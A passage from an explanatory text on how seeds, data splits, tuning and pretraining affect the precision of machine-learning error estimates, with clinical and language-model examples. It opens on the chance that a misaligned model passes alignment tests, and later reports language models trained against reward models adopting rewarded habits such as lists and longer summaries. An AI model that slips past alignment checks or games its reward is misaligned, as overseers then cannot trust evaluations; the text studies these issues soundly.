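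The 50% figure also depends on each idea having an independent 10% chance of working. A commenter on MacDermott's post thought it more likely that many ideas work or almost none do. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%. If 20% work, the first model to pass has a 69% chance of being aligned, and if none work, a misaligned model will eventually pass. The accepted model therefore has about a 35% chance of being aligned, not 50%. The number of failures before the first pass gives some information about which case applies, because the first pass takes about four models on average if 20% of the ideas work and ten if none do.

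## Experiments that retrain with new seeds, data splits and hyperparameters

A hospital that trains ten models can give each one a new seed, a new data split, newly tuned hyperparameters or all three. The average of their scores is more precise when the runs have less in common. Researchers have measured how much each change helps by retraining real models hundreds or thousands of times, and the benefit depends on the learner and the data.

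### The variance of an average of correlated runs

The formula behind Nadeau and Bengio's correction gives the variance of an average of $k$ scores, where each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$. It adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, then divides by $k^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{R}_k) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}{k}.$$

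For scores with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard error of the average is:

| Correlation | 10 runs | 100 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

At a correlation of 0.6, ten runs are worth only 1.6 independent ones, and ninety more would hardly help.

Scores are correlated when the runs share something that affects their scores. Suppose the hospital tunes once and uses the winning settings in all ten runs. Each score is then the sum of the pipeline error, a shared deviation $b$ that depends on the settings, and an individual deviation. If $\rho = 0.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the shared deviation has variance 0.8 and the individual deviation has variance 3.2.

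In a single study, $b$ is fixed, so it biases the average. If the search happened to pick settings 0.9 points worse than it usually finds, the average will settle 0.9 points too high however many runs the hospital adds. If the hospital repeated the whole study, including the search, $b$ would vary between studies, and the runs within each study would be correlated because they share the same $b$.

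These are two descriptions of the same error, so an analyst should count it only once. The mean squared error over repeated studies is $0.8 + 3.2/10 = 1.12$, and its square root is the 1.06 points in the table. Adding a squared bias of 0.8 would count the error twice and raise the result to 1.39 points. The mean squared error formula in Bouthillier and colleagues' paper has both a correlation term and a squared bias term, so anyone using it has to put each shared choice in one term or the other.

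### Which random choices change the score most

In 2005, Hothorn and colleagues proposed a framework for comparing learning algorithms that averages over all sources of randomness, including tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues extended it and measured each source separately on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks with the text model BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule.

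For each source of variation, they fixed everything else and retrained 200 times. To vary the data, they drew bootstrap samples for training and tested on the examples left out. To vary the hyperparameter tuning, they ran 20 independent searches with each of three methods, trying up to 200 settings per search.

The data generally caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. Hyperparameter tuning caused about as much variance on average as the initial weights, but most researchers who repeat their experiments redraw only the weights. The separate variances don't add up to the total because the sources interact.

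In the three classification tasks, the variance from redrawing the data was close to what a binomial formula predicts for a test set of that size. Much of this variance therefore seems to come from which examples were in the test set rather than from real differences between the trained models.

### Tuning once or in every run

Bouthillier and colleagues then compared averages of up to 100 runs. Their ideal estimator, which tunes the hyperparameters again in every run, took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, while the version that tunes them only once took 21 hours.

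The precision of the version that uses less compute depended on what changed between runs. If only the initial weights changed, 100 runs were at best about as precise as two ideal runs. With new data splits, they were as precise as two to ten ideal runs, depending on the task. When everything except the tuning was redrawn, they were as precise as two to 100 ideal runs.

The correlation formula explains these figures. If 100 runs are equivalent to two independent ones, their correlation is about 0.5, and if they are equivalent to ten, it is about 0.09. Holding more things fixed makes the scores vary less within the study, but it doesn't make their average more precise, because the fixed choices affect every score and averaging can't remove an effect that all the runs share. Redrawing a source turns part of this shared error into individual errors, which do average out.

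The ideal runs are independent only if we take the dataset as given. The target in this experiment is the average over all possible splits of that dataset. The comparison therefore leaves out the sampling variance, which adding more splits cannot reduce.

### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

If one seed scores a point higher than another on the same test set, its model may be better or just lucky with the test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, separated these explanations using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times with different seeds, for 64 passes through the training data each time. The average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

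Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so choosing the best of many seeds would have gained almost nothing on new images.

The method for measuring the real differences starts from the share of runs $\varepsilon_i$ that misclassify test image $i$. If a mistake on one image tells us nothing about a run's mistakes on the others, luck alone gives the test score a variance of

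$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

The observed variance beyond this, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, comes from real differences in model error. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 points for the real differences. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation of the real differences was 0.52 points, so seeds matter for a network that hasn't finished training.

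Jordan also derived a shortcut for two-class problems. Suppose the runs are well calibrated as a group, meaning that when 70% of them call an image pneumonia, it is pneumonia 70% of the time. If all seeds are equally good, the variance of the score over seeds on a fixed test set is on average $R/(2n)$, where $R$ is the error rate and $n$ is the number of test examples. For the hospital, with a 12% error rate and 180 test images, the standard deviation is 1.8 points, so its seeds could easily produce scores of 10% and 14% without any real difference between the models.

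This also changes how we should read the finding by Bouthillier and colleagues that seed variance is nearly half the data variance. The binomial variance of a test score is $R(1-R)/n$, so at low error rates $R/(2n)$ is about half of it. We would therefore expect roughly this ratio in a two-class task even if every seed were equally good.

Some training procedures do have good and bad seeds. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT (trained them further on a new task) 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the real differences between the trained models had a standard deviation of only 0.21. For the larger model, whose training was unstable, these were 2.24 and 2.08. When training is this unstable, a seed that does well on one test set will probably do well on another, so it makes sense to train several models and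 keep the best.

Observed variance can rise slightly while real variance rises a lot. When Jordan doubled the best learning rate for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated real variance rose fivefold. All these experiments kept the training data fixed, so they don't show how much models trained on different samples would vary. Differences between seeds were larger on unfamiliar kinds of images than on familiar ones.

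### How much extra test data the splits are worth

Eve and colleagues study how quickly the average becomes a better estimate of the pipeline error as runs are added, each with a new split and a new seed. They express the improvement as a *sample gain* so that learners can be compared. If 20 splits have a sample gain of 8, their average has as little test noise as a single split whose test set is eight times as large.

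Measuring the gain requires far more data than a normal study has:

1. Draw a small study set from a very large dataset and make $K$ random splits of it.
2. Train a model on each split and score it on that split's test part.
3. Score the same model on a huge separate set, which gives almost exactly its true error.
4. Subtract the second score from the first and average the differences over the $K$ splits.
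5. Repeat with new study sets and compute the variance of this average.
6. Find how large the test set of a single split would have to be to give the same variance.

The experiments used artificial regression data, images of lymph-node tissue that may contain cancer, and restaurant and shop reviews rated from one to five. They used a fifth of each study set for testing. The table shows the gains for 1,000 training examples from the artificial data, 400 tissue images and 1,000 reviews.

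| Data | Learner | 5 splits | 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Artificial | ExtraTrees (averaged decision trees) | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Artificial | Small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Artificial | Regression on random features | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Tissue images | DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Tissue images | MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Tissue images | WideResNet101_2 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
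| Reviews | BERT | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Reviews | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| Reviews | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The gains on real data come from only 50 repetitions and are uncertain. For WideResNet101_2 with 20 splits, the 95% interval runs from 7.9 to 16.7.

With 200 splits, ridge regression and ExtraTrees reached gains of 4.8 and 4.9, close to the ratio of 5 between the size of the whole study set and that of one test part. The neural network and the random-feature model exceeded this ratio, with gains of 9.9 and 14.8. These two learners produce noticeably different models each time, and two models may make different mistakes on the same example, so testing an example again with another model gives some new information.

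This fits the theory of O'Connell and Speiser, in which repeating k-fold cross-validation helps little if the learner is stable. It also shows that stopping once every example has been in a test part, as is common, can be wasteful for neural networks. On the tissue images, repeated five-fold cross-validation and independent random splits gave similar gains after 20 splits.

Because step 4 subtracts each model's own true error, the sample gain measures only the noise around the trained models' average error, not the difference between that average and the pipeline error. If the hospital's 900 patients happen to produce unusually good models, a gain of 11 does not correct for this.

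Tuning inside each run can increase the gain. On the artificial data with 20 splits, the small neural network's gain was 6.8 with fixed settings and 14.2 with a grid search. The grid search chose different network designs for different splits. For ExtraTrees, it chose nearly the same settings every time, and the gain was 3.8, compared with 4.3 without tuning. A larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a more precise final estimate, because the individual scores may be noisier with tuning.

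### Deciding when to stop splitting

A hospital can't measure its sample gain, because it has no huge separate set. Eve and colleagues therefore propose a statistic called *redundancy*, which the hospital can compute after three splits. For each pair of splits, it takes the images that both models were tested on, about 36 of the 900, and computes the correlation between the two models' losses on them. It averages these correlations over the pairs and multiplies by the share of data in each test part. Writing $\omega$ for the result, the predicted gain is

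$$G_K \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\omega}.$$

This is the correlation formula again, with $\omega$ as the correlation between the runs' test noise. If two models' losses on the same images have a correlation of 0.4, then $\omega = 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. The gain would be 7.9 with 20 splits and could not exceed 12.5 with any number of splits. If the losses were identical, $\omega$ would be 0.2, and the gain would be 4.2 with 20 splits, with a limit of 5.

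Across 663 simulated configurations, redundancy averaged over repeated studies had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain at 20 splits. Redundancy measured in a single study predicts the gain less accurately. When Eve and colleagues divided the runs of a separate test into thirds by redundancy, the gain was at least 7 in 34% of runs in the lowest third and 2% in the highest. High redundancy is therefore a fairly good reason to stop adding splits, but low redundancy shows only that more may be worthwhile. The formula overestimates the gain for very small datasets, where each example has a large influence on the models that train on it.

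### Why new seeds on one split stop helping

Deep-learning researchers often keep one fixed split, retrain with several seeds and average the scores. Eve and colleagues divide the test noise of a single run into two parts. One part, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}$, comes from having easy or hard examples in the test set, and affects every model trained on that split. The other, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{fit}}$, comes from which of those examples a particular model gets wrong. After $K$ seeds on the same split, the variance is

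$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{fit}}}{K}.$$

More seeds can't reduce the first term. To measure its size, Eve and colleagues trained each learner 20 times on artificial data, either with new seeds on one split or with a new split each time. Each training set had 100 examples.

| Learner | Share of noise from the particular fit | Gain, one split | Gain, new splits |
|---|---|---|---|
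| Ridge regression | 0% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| ExtraTrees | 1% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Small neural network | 55% | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Regression on random features | 65% | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Ridge regression has no internal randomness, so training it 20 times on one split produces 20 identical models. Repeated training on one split does help the neural network, but training it once on each of 20 new splits helps about three times as much.

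Jordan's shortcut suggests a similar limit for the hospital. With a 12% error rate and 180 test images, the total test noise has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the models are well calibrated as a group and equally good, averaging over an unlimited number of seeds reduces this only to 1.6 points, which cuts the variance by a factor of 2.3.

### When rare failures decide which method is better

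Eve and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews. They trained each model 1,000 times, on 20 splits of each of 50 study sets, and measured the true accuracies on 600,000 other reviews. BERT was 0.56 percentage points more accurate on average. Yet BERT scored higher on a single split in only 24% of the study sets, and enlarging the test set did not raise that share.

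XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher than BERT, but in a few runs it failed to learn properly, and those very low scores pulled its average below BERT's. With 20 splits, most studies included some of these failed runs, and the average put BERT first in 56% of them. A larger test set wouldn't help find these failed runs because it measures the same trained model more precisely, and that model usually isn't from one of them.

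Suppose one method always has an accuracy of 60%, and another has 61% in 95% of runs and 30% in the rest. The second method is more accurate in 95% of comparisons, but its average accuracy is lower, at 59.45%. A hospital that deploys each new model without checking it should prefer the first method, unless it can recognise a failed run and retrain, in which case it should prefer the second.

The same choice arises in a test that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend for comparing algorithms. They call A meaningfully better than B if A wins often enough when both train on the same random splits, and they suggest a threshold of 75%. In simulations based on their five tasks, this test had about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, while comparing a single run of each method missed about 75%. Because the test measures how often a method wins, it would tend to favour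 XLM-RoBERTa of the two text models, even though BERT has the higher average.

Repeated splits can rank two methods correctly even when the difference between them isn't statistically significant. With 640 tissue images for training, WideResNet101_2 correctly ranked below MobileNetV2 in all 50 studies of 20 splits each. The difference was significant in only 26% of those studies under the test based on Nadeau and Bengio's corrected variance, because adding splits can't reduce the test's standard error below a fixed level.

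### Seeds in language models

Training a large language model from scratch costs too much to repeat often, so the best evidence on pre-training (the first, general stage of training on text) comes from smaller models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the training loss had suddenly jumped.

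Models with similar average accuracy still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. We can't infer from fifty runs how often much larger models fail, but the loss jumps show that pre-training is sometimes less stable than the averages suggest.

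The spread in final loss seems to depend little on which random choice changes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models of 300 million parameters with different initial weights, five with different data orders and five with both changed. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, respectively. If the two sources acted independently, changing both would have given about 0.0105, although five runs are too few to measure such differences well. Training may be so sensitive that almost any small change at the start leads to a different model, an explanation Jordan tested on images. An analyst therefore loses little by changing the initial weights and the data order together.

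Fine-tuning can be much less stable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained large language models to reason in Greek in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They spent several weeks building new training datasets because accuracy wasn't improving, then retrained one configuration with three seeds. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. The low-scoring model did badly on logic questions and omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time. All three models reasoned in Greek, so the behaviour the training was meant to produce didn't depend on the seed.

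From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many seeds each method would need to detect a difference $\Delta$ with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28) \times 4.4}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

This gives about 11 seeds per method for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. But the standard deviation of 4.4 points is an unreliable estimate because it comes from only three runs. Even if the scores were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 2.3 to 28 points. Two of the scores are similar and the third is much lower, so they could also come from a procedure that is usually stable and occasionally fails.

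In other fine-tuning experiments, the variation between seeds depended heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds on standard language tests. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.3 points on a test of whether two questions are duplicates and 0.4 on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, but it was much larger on many other tasks. No seed was consistently best, not even 42, which some researchers consider lucky.

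Safety scores can also vary with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made every tested model more harmful. For a model with one billion parameters, the harmfulness score after four passes through the data ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 over five seeds. A single run would have been enough to show that safety got worse, but a developer comparing two fine-tuning datasets with one run each could easily mistake a gap of 0.05 caused by the seed for an effect of the data.

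Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has given mixed results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. Its method averaged 42.8% and a competing method 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference is several times its standard error. A third method averaged 42.9%, which is too close to the SD-Search result to rank the two.

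Seed noise can be larger when the training procedure is less established. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tested whether AI agents can improve a 4-billion-parameter language model. Most scores had a standard deviation of one to three points over three training seeds, but the coding score after one agent's training had a standard deviation of 6.9. That score averaged 63.9, compared with 65.0 before training. With this much noise, the difference doesn't show whether the training helped or did harm.

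Using the same seeds for two methods can make a comparison much more precise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a language model benefits from first training on artificial strings of brackets. Across three seeds, the ordinary model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and training on brackets first added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the same seeds. Comparing runs with different seeds could have shown a gain anywhere from 1.4 to 2.2 points. Even with paired seeds, the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

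Some papers report variation over seeds without retraining, so the seed controls only how a finished model samples its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points over 20 such seeds, with the highest values on mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), the score of a model that always chose its most likely next word varied by less than 0.5 points. According to the benchmark's documentation, this figure should not be used as a margin of error, because every repetition used the same questions and the choice of questions causes most of the uncertainty.

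### What to redraw first

If the hospital has little data and can train only a fixed number of models, it should vary the data split first. A new split changes both the training and test images, and training on it takes no more computation than training again on the old split. Each run should also use a new seed, which adds no computation. Twenty runs could be four rounds of five-fold cross-validation, with a new partition in each round and a new seed for every model.

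Whether to repeat the tuning depends on how much the winning settings affect the score. In the earlier example, the tuning result accounts for 0.8 of the total variance of 4. If one search takes 50 trainings and we ignore the error from reusing the same patients, the hospital could spend 510 trainings on ten searches with one final model each, for a standard error of 0.63 points, or on one search followed by 460 models, for a standard error of 0.90. With only 102 trainings, two searches with one final model each would give a standard error of 1.41, and one search followed by 52 models would give 0.93.

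In general, tuning once and training many models is about as precise as $1/\rho$ complete runs, which is five here. If the hospital has enough compute for more than five searches, it should repeat the tuning. If not, it will get a more precise average by tuning once, but reusing the settings on new splits causes the tuning leak described earlier. It can avoid the leak by running one search inside each of five outer folds and training the best settings from each search with four seeds, which takes 270 trainings in total. The hospital needs to redraw architectures only if the pipeline will choose them again in deployment.

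Language-model developers often have a fixed training set and a separate test, so they choose between more seeds and more test questions. In the Greek experiment, the limited number of questions gave a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, while one seed in three changed the score by almost 8 points, so more seeds should come first. If a model's seeds differ by half a point, a few hundred more test questions may help more than another training run.

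To find the cause of a bad run, the hospital needs a different experiment, because it can't tell whether the split or the seed caused a failure if both change in every run. It can retrain on the original split with several new seeds, then retrain with the original seed on several new splits. If most models fail on the original split and few fail on the others, the hospital should examine the X-rays in the original training set.

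## Evidence from shifted data and deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far assumes that each X-ray is an independent draw and that future X-rays come from the same distribution as the 900 in the study. Both assumptions fail in practice because patients come back for further scans, scanners and treatments change, and other hospitals start using the software. Analysts can account for some of this in cross-validation by splitting the data differently, but some changes don't appear in the data.

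### Several X-rays from the same patient

Suppose the 900 X-rays come from 300 patients, with three images each. If the hospital assigns images to five folds at random, the chance that a held-out image is in the same fold as both of that patient's other images is $\frac{179}{899}\times\frac{178}{898}$, or about 4%. For the other 96% of held-out images, the model has trained on at least one other image of the same patient and may have learned to associate that patient's pacemaker or old scar with pneumonia.

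If the model is wrong on 8% of images from patients it trained on and 14% of images from new patients, random folds give an average error of about 8.2%. Averaging over more seeds, splits and architectures would only make the 8.2% estimate more precise.

Grouped cross-validation assigns whole patients to folds. Images from the same patient are not independent, but the patients are, so the earlier proof of unbiasedness still holds if we replace "a new example" with "an example from a new patient". The expected average is now 14%. An emergency department needs this figure, while a clinic that only monitors its existing patients may care more about the 8.2%.

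If some patients have many more images than others, the hospital also has to choose between averaging over all images, which gives the error per X-ray, and averaging the patients' own mean errors, which gives the error for a typical patient.

Including several images of the same patient also makes the estimate less precise. If the losses on each patient's three images have a correlation of 0.4, then by the formula for correlated runs, the variance of the test noise is $1 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.8$ times what it would be with independent images, so 900 images give the same precision as 500 independent ones.

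If the hospital wants to sell its software to other hospitals, the relevant way to group the data is by hospital. Suppose the X-rays come from six hospitals, and each hospital is held out in turn while models are trained on the other five. The error rates on the held-out hospitals are 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 20%. The mean is 13%, but a rough calculation that treats the six results as independent and normally distributed gives a 95% prediction interval of 3 to 23% for a seventh hospital. More images from the same six hospitals would hardly narrow it.

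### Clinical models at new hospitals

In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict whether intensive-care patients will deteriorate. Only 84 studies had tested a model at a hospital that contributed no development data, and 82 of these reported the AUC. The AUC averaged 3.7 points lower at the new hospital than in internal validation (95% interval 2.7 to 5.2). It fell by more than 5 points in about half the cases and rose by more than 5 points in 5.5%. The largest drop was 39 points and the largest gain was 14.

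The new hospital probably doesn't explain the whole drop. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one with the best internal score. That score was partly luck and would have dropped somewhat even on new patients from the same hospital. The AUC also depends on the mix of patients, because a model can rank them more easily if some are very ill and others nearly well. Also, 70 of the 84 studies used at least one of the same two American databases, so they provide far fewer than 84 independent checks.

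Other reviews differ on whether AUC falls in external validation. According to *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), the AUC often fell by nearly 5 to 10 points in external data. In *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* (2026), the pooled AUC was 0.76 in internal validation and 0.72 in external validation, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025) found a higher pooled AUC in external validation, 0.87 compared with 0.83. But only six of its 30 studies did both kinds of validation, so the two figures come mostly from different models.

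### Testing forward in time

Random folds also let a model train on data collected after the data it is tested on. Suppose the hospital collected its 900 X-rays over 36 months, 25 a month, and bought a new scanner after month 30. With five random folds, every model trains on about four-fifths of the new scanner's images, so the average doesn't show how badly a model does on images from a scanner that was not in its training data.

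A forward-in-time test avoids this:

1. Sort the X-rays by date.
2. Train on the first 24 months and test on the next three.
3. Move the cut-off three months later, and train and test again.
4. Repeat until the data run out, then average the scores.

The hospital gets four models, trained on 600, 675, 750 and 825 images and each tested on the next 75. The third model trains on months 1 to 30, and images from the new scanner first appear in its test set. The average of the four test errors estimates the error in the three months after training, so it suits a hospital that retrains every three months. If the hospital plans to use one model for a year, each test period should be a year long. The early models train on fewer images than the final one will, so the average usually overestimates the final model's error somewhat.

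Four test periods are only four examples of how conditions can change. If no scanner had changed during those 36 months, the test would give no information about errors on the next scanner.

*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) lists a few models tested both internally and on new data. One had an AUC of 0.88 in internal validation, 0.84 in later patients and 0.82 at another location. Another scored 0.86 both internally and in external data, and 0.84 in a prospective test on patients who arrived after the study began. These losses are small, but results for other models in the review varied more. One fell from 0.91 to between 0.76 and 0.87 at four other sites. Another scored 0.72 internally, 0.58 in one external dataset and 0.80 in a second.

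Prospective tests come closest to measuring error in use, but they are rare. Of the 75 studies of intensive-care sepsis models in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), 27 reported external validation and only three had prospective evidence. Even a prospective test can differ from routine use, because once doctors act on a model's warnings, a patient who recovers because of early treatment may look like a false alarm.

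### Models that tie on held-out data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that how much a new distribution harms a model can depend on the seed. It can therefore matter which model from a pipeline the hospital deploys. They call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

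One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. With $I$ infected people, $S$ people who can still catch the disease and a population of $N$, the number infected changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. Early on, $S$ is close to $N$ and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data therefore determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten-day infections gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two-day infections. Both fit the early weeks equally well, but in the first case 30% of the population is infected at the peak and in the second only 4.5%. The starting values of the fitting procedure decide which answer comes out.

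D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, on ImageNet from one pretrained model, changing the seed and how they drew the initial weights of the new layer. They tested all the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, digitally degraded versions of them, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over the retrained models in brackets.

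| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread between models was up to about 20 times as large on the degraded images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor guide to which models were more robust. Its correlation with accuracy on each kind of degraded image was too weak to distinguish from zero, and its rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

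However, the seed mattered less than the change in data for predicting error in deployment. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 model's accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points. A developer who used the cross-validation average to predict accuracy on pixelated images would overestimate it by more than 50 points with nearly any seed.

Jordan's later work on CIFAR-10 supports the general pattern, since seeds made almost no real difference on familiar images and more on unfamiliar ones. The medical evidence in the 2020 paper is weaker. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of such images did not seem to explain this. Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation was hard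 to explain by chance for only one of the four types that D'Amour and colleagues checked.

### Redrawing only the last stage of training

The BiT models all started from the same pretrained network, so their spread doesn't include any differences that a new pretraining run would have caused. Sharing one pretrained network is usual for large models because pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning.

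D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how closely each model's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models with the same pretraining tended to have similar values.

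Let $\sigma_P^2$ be the variance of a score due to pretraining and $\sigma_F^2$ the variance due to fine-tuning. With $M$ pretraining runs and $J$ fine-tunings of each, the average score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{MJ}.$$

A developer with one pretrained model has $M = 1$. As with settings tuned only once, extra runs shrink only the second term. The usual formula leaves out the first and gives a variance of $\sigma_F^2/J$, which is too small by a factor of

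$$1 + \frac{J\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

The F statistic estimates this quantity in a design like the one for BERT. D'Amour and colleagues report an F of 7.9 for the pronoun models' reliance on gender and 49 for their accuracy. If they had fine-tuned a single pretrained model 20 times, the usual standard error would therefore have been too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{7.9} = 2.8$ for reliance on gender and 7 for accuracy. These factors are rough because they come from five pretraining runs, and the differences in accuracy were tiny in absolute terms.

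The developer has to count the pretraining variance if it wants to know how its next pretrained model will behave. But a developer that will fine-tune the same pretrained model every month can leave it out, because its future models will all share that pretraining.

### Reward models and their pretraining seeds

Differences between pretraining runs can carry over into other models. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed determined both the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size.

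The 25 reward models had nearly equal accuracies on held-out comparisons between answers, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used each model to pick the best of several answers and scored that answer with the other models. Models that shared the picking model's pretraining gave noticeably higher scores than models with different pretraining. Two models with different pretraining picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chat assistant. A developer who checked a reward model only against copies with new fine-tuning seeds would therefore overestimate how good its choices are.

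Agreement fell further when they trained a language model to earn high scores, because the training produced answers unlike those in the comparison data. An earlier workshop version, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, describes the resulting language models as "heavily influenced" by the reward model's pretraining seed.

Averaging the scores of several reward models helped more when the models had different pretraining seeds. In a test of summaries chosen with the largest reward models, a still larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original language model. It scored the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when the choice was based on a single model's score, 87.3% when it was based on the average of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% when the five had different pretraining seeds.

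Some failures appeared with every seed. About 8% of the answers in the assistant's comparison data were lists, but after the assistant was trained on the average score of five reward models, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models all rewarded these habits, so the spread between their scores did not reveal the problem. Varying the pretraining seed can reveal errors that differ between models, but not errors that the data and the training method produce every time.

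### What smaller models can show

A developer who can't repeat a large pretraining run can repeat a small one, but the evidence is mixed on how well the results carry over to the larger size. In the reward-model experiment, the gap between shared and different pretraining persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, so a developer could have found the problem at the smallest size. But in the PolyPythias experiment on pretraining seeds, both runs with unusual accuracy were at the largest of the five sizes. Someone who had trained only the four smaller sizes would have expected the largest to give more stable results than it did.

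Small models can also help to divide a computing budget. If one pretraining run costs $C$ times as much as one fine-tuning, the most precise average for a given budget uses about

$$J = \sqrt{C\,\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_P^2}}$$

fine-tunings per pretraining run. For $C = 100$ and the variances implied by the BERT gender measure, this is 17. The formula assumes at least two pretraining runs, since $\sigma_P^2$ can't be estimated from one.

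### Testing the training process in simulated worlds

Every method so far reuses data from the world as it is. Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed drawing new worlds as well. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025), the object of the test is the code that produces an aligned model, not any one model:

1. Build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people.
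2. Run the whole training process separately in each environment.
3. Let the resulting model act in its environment.
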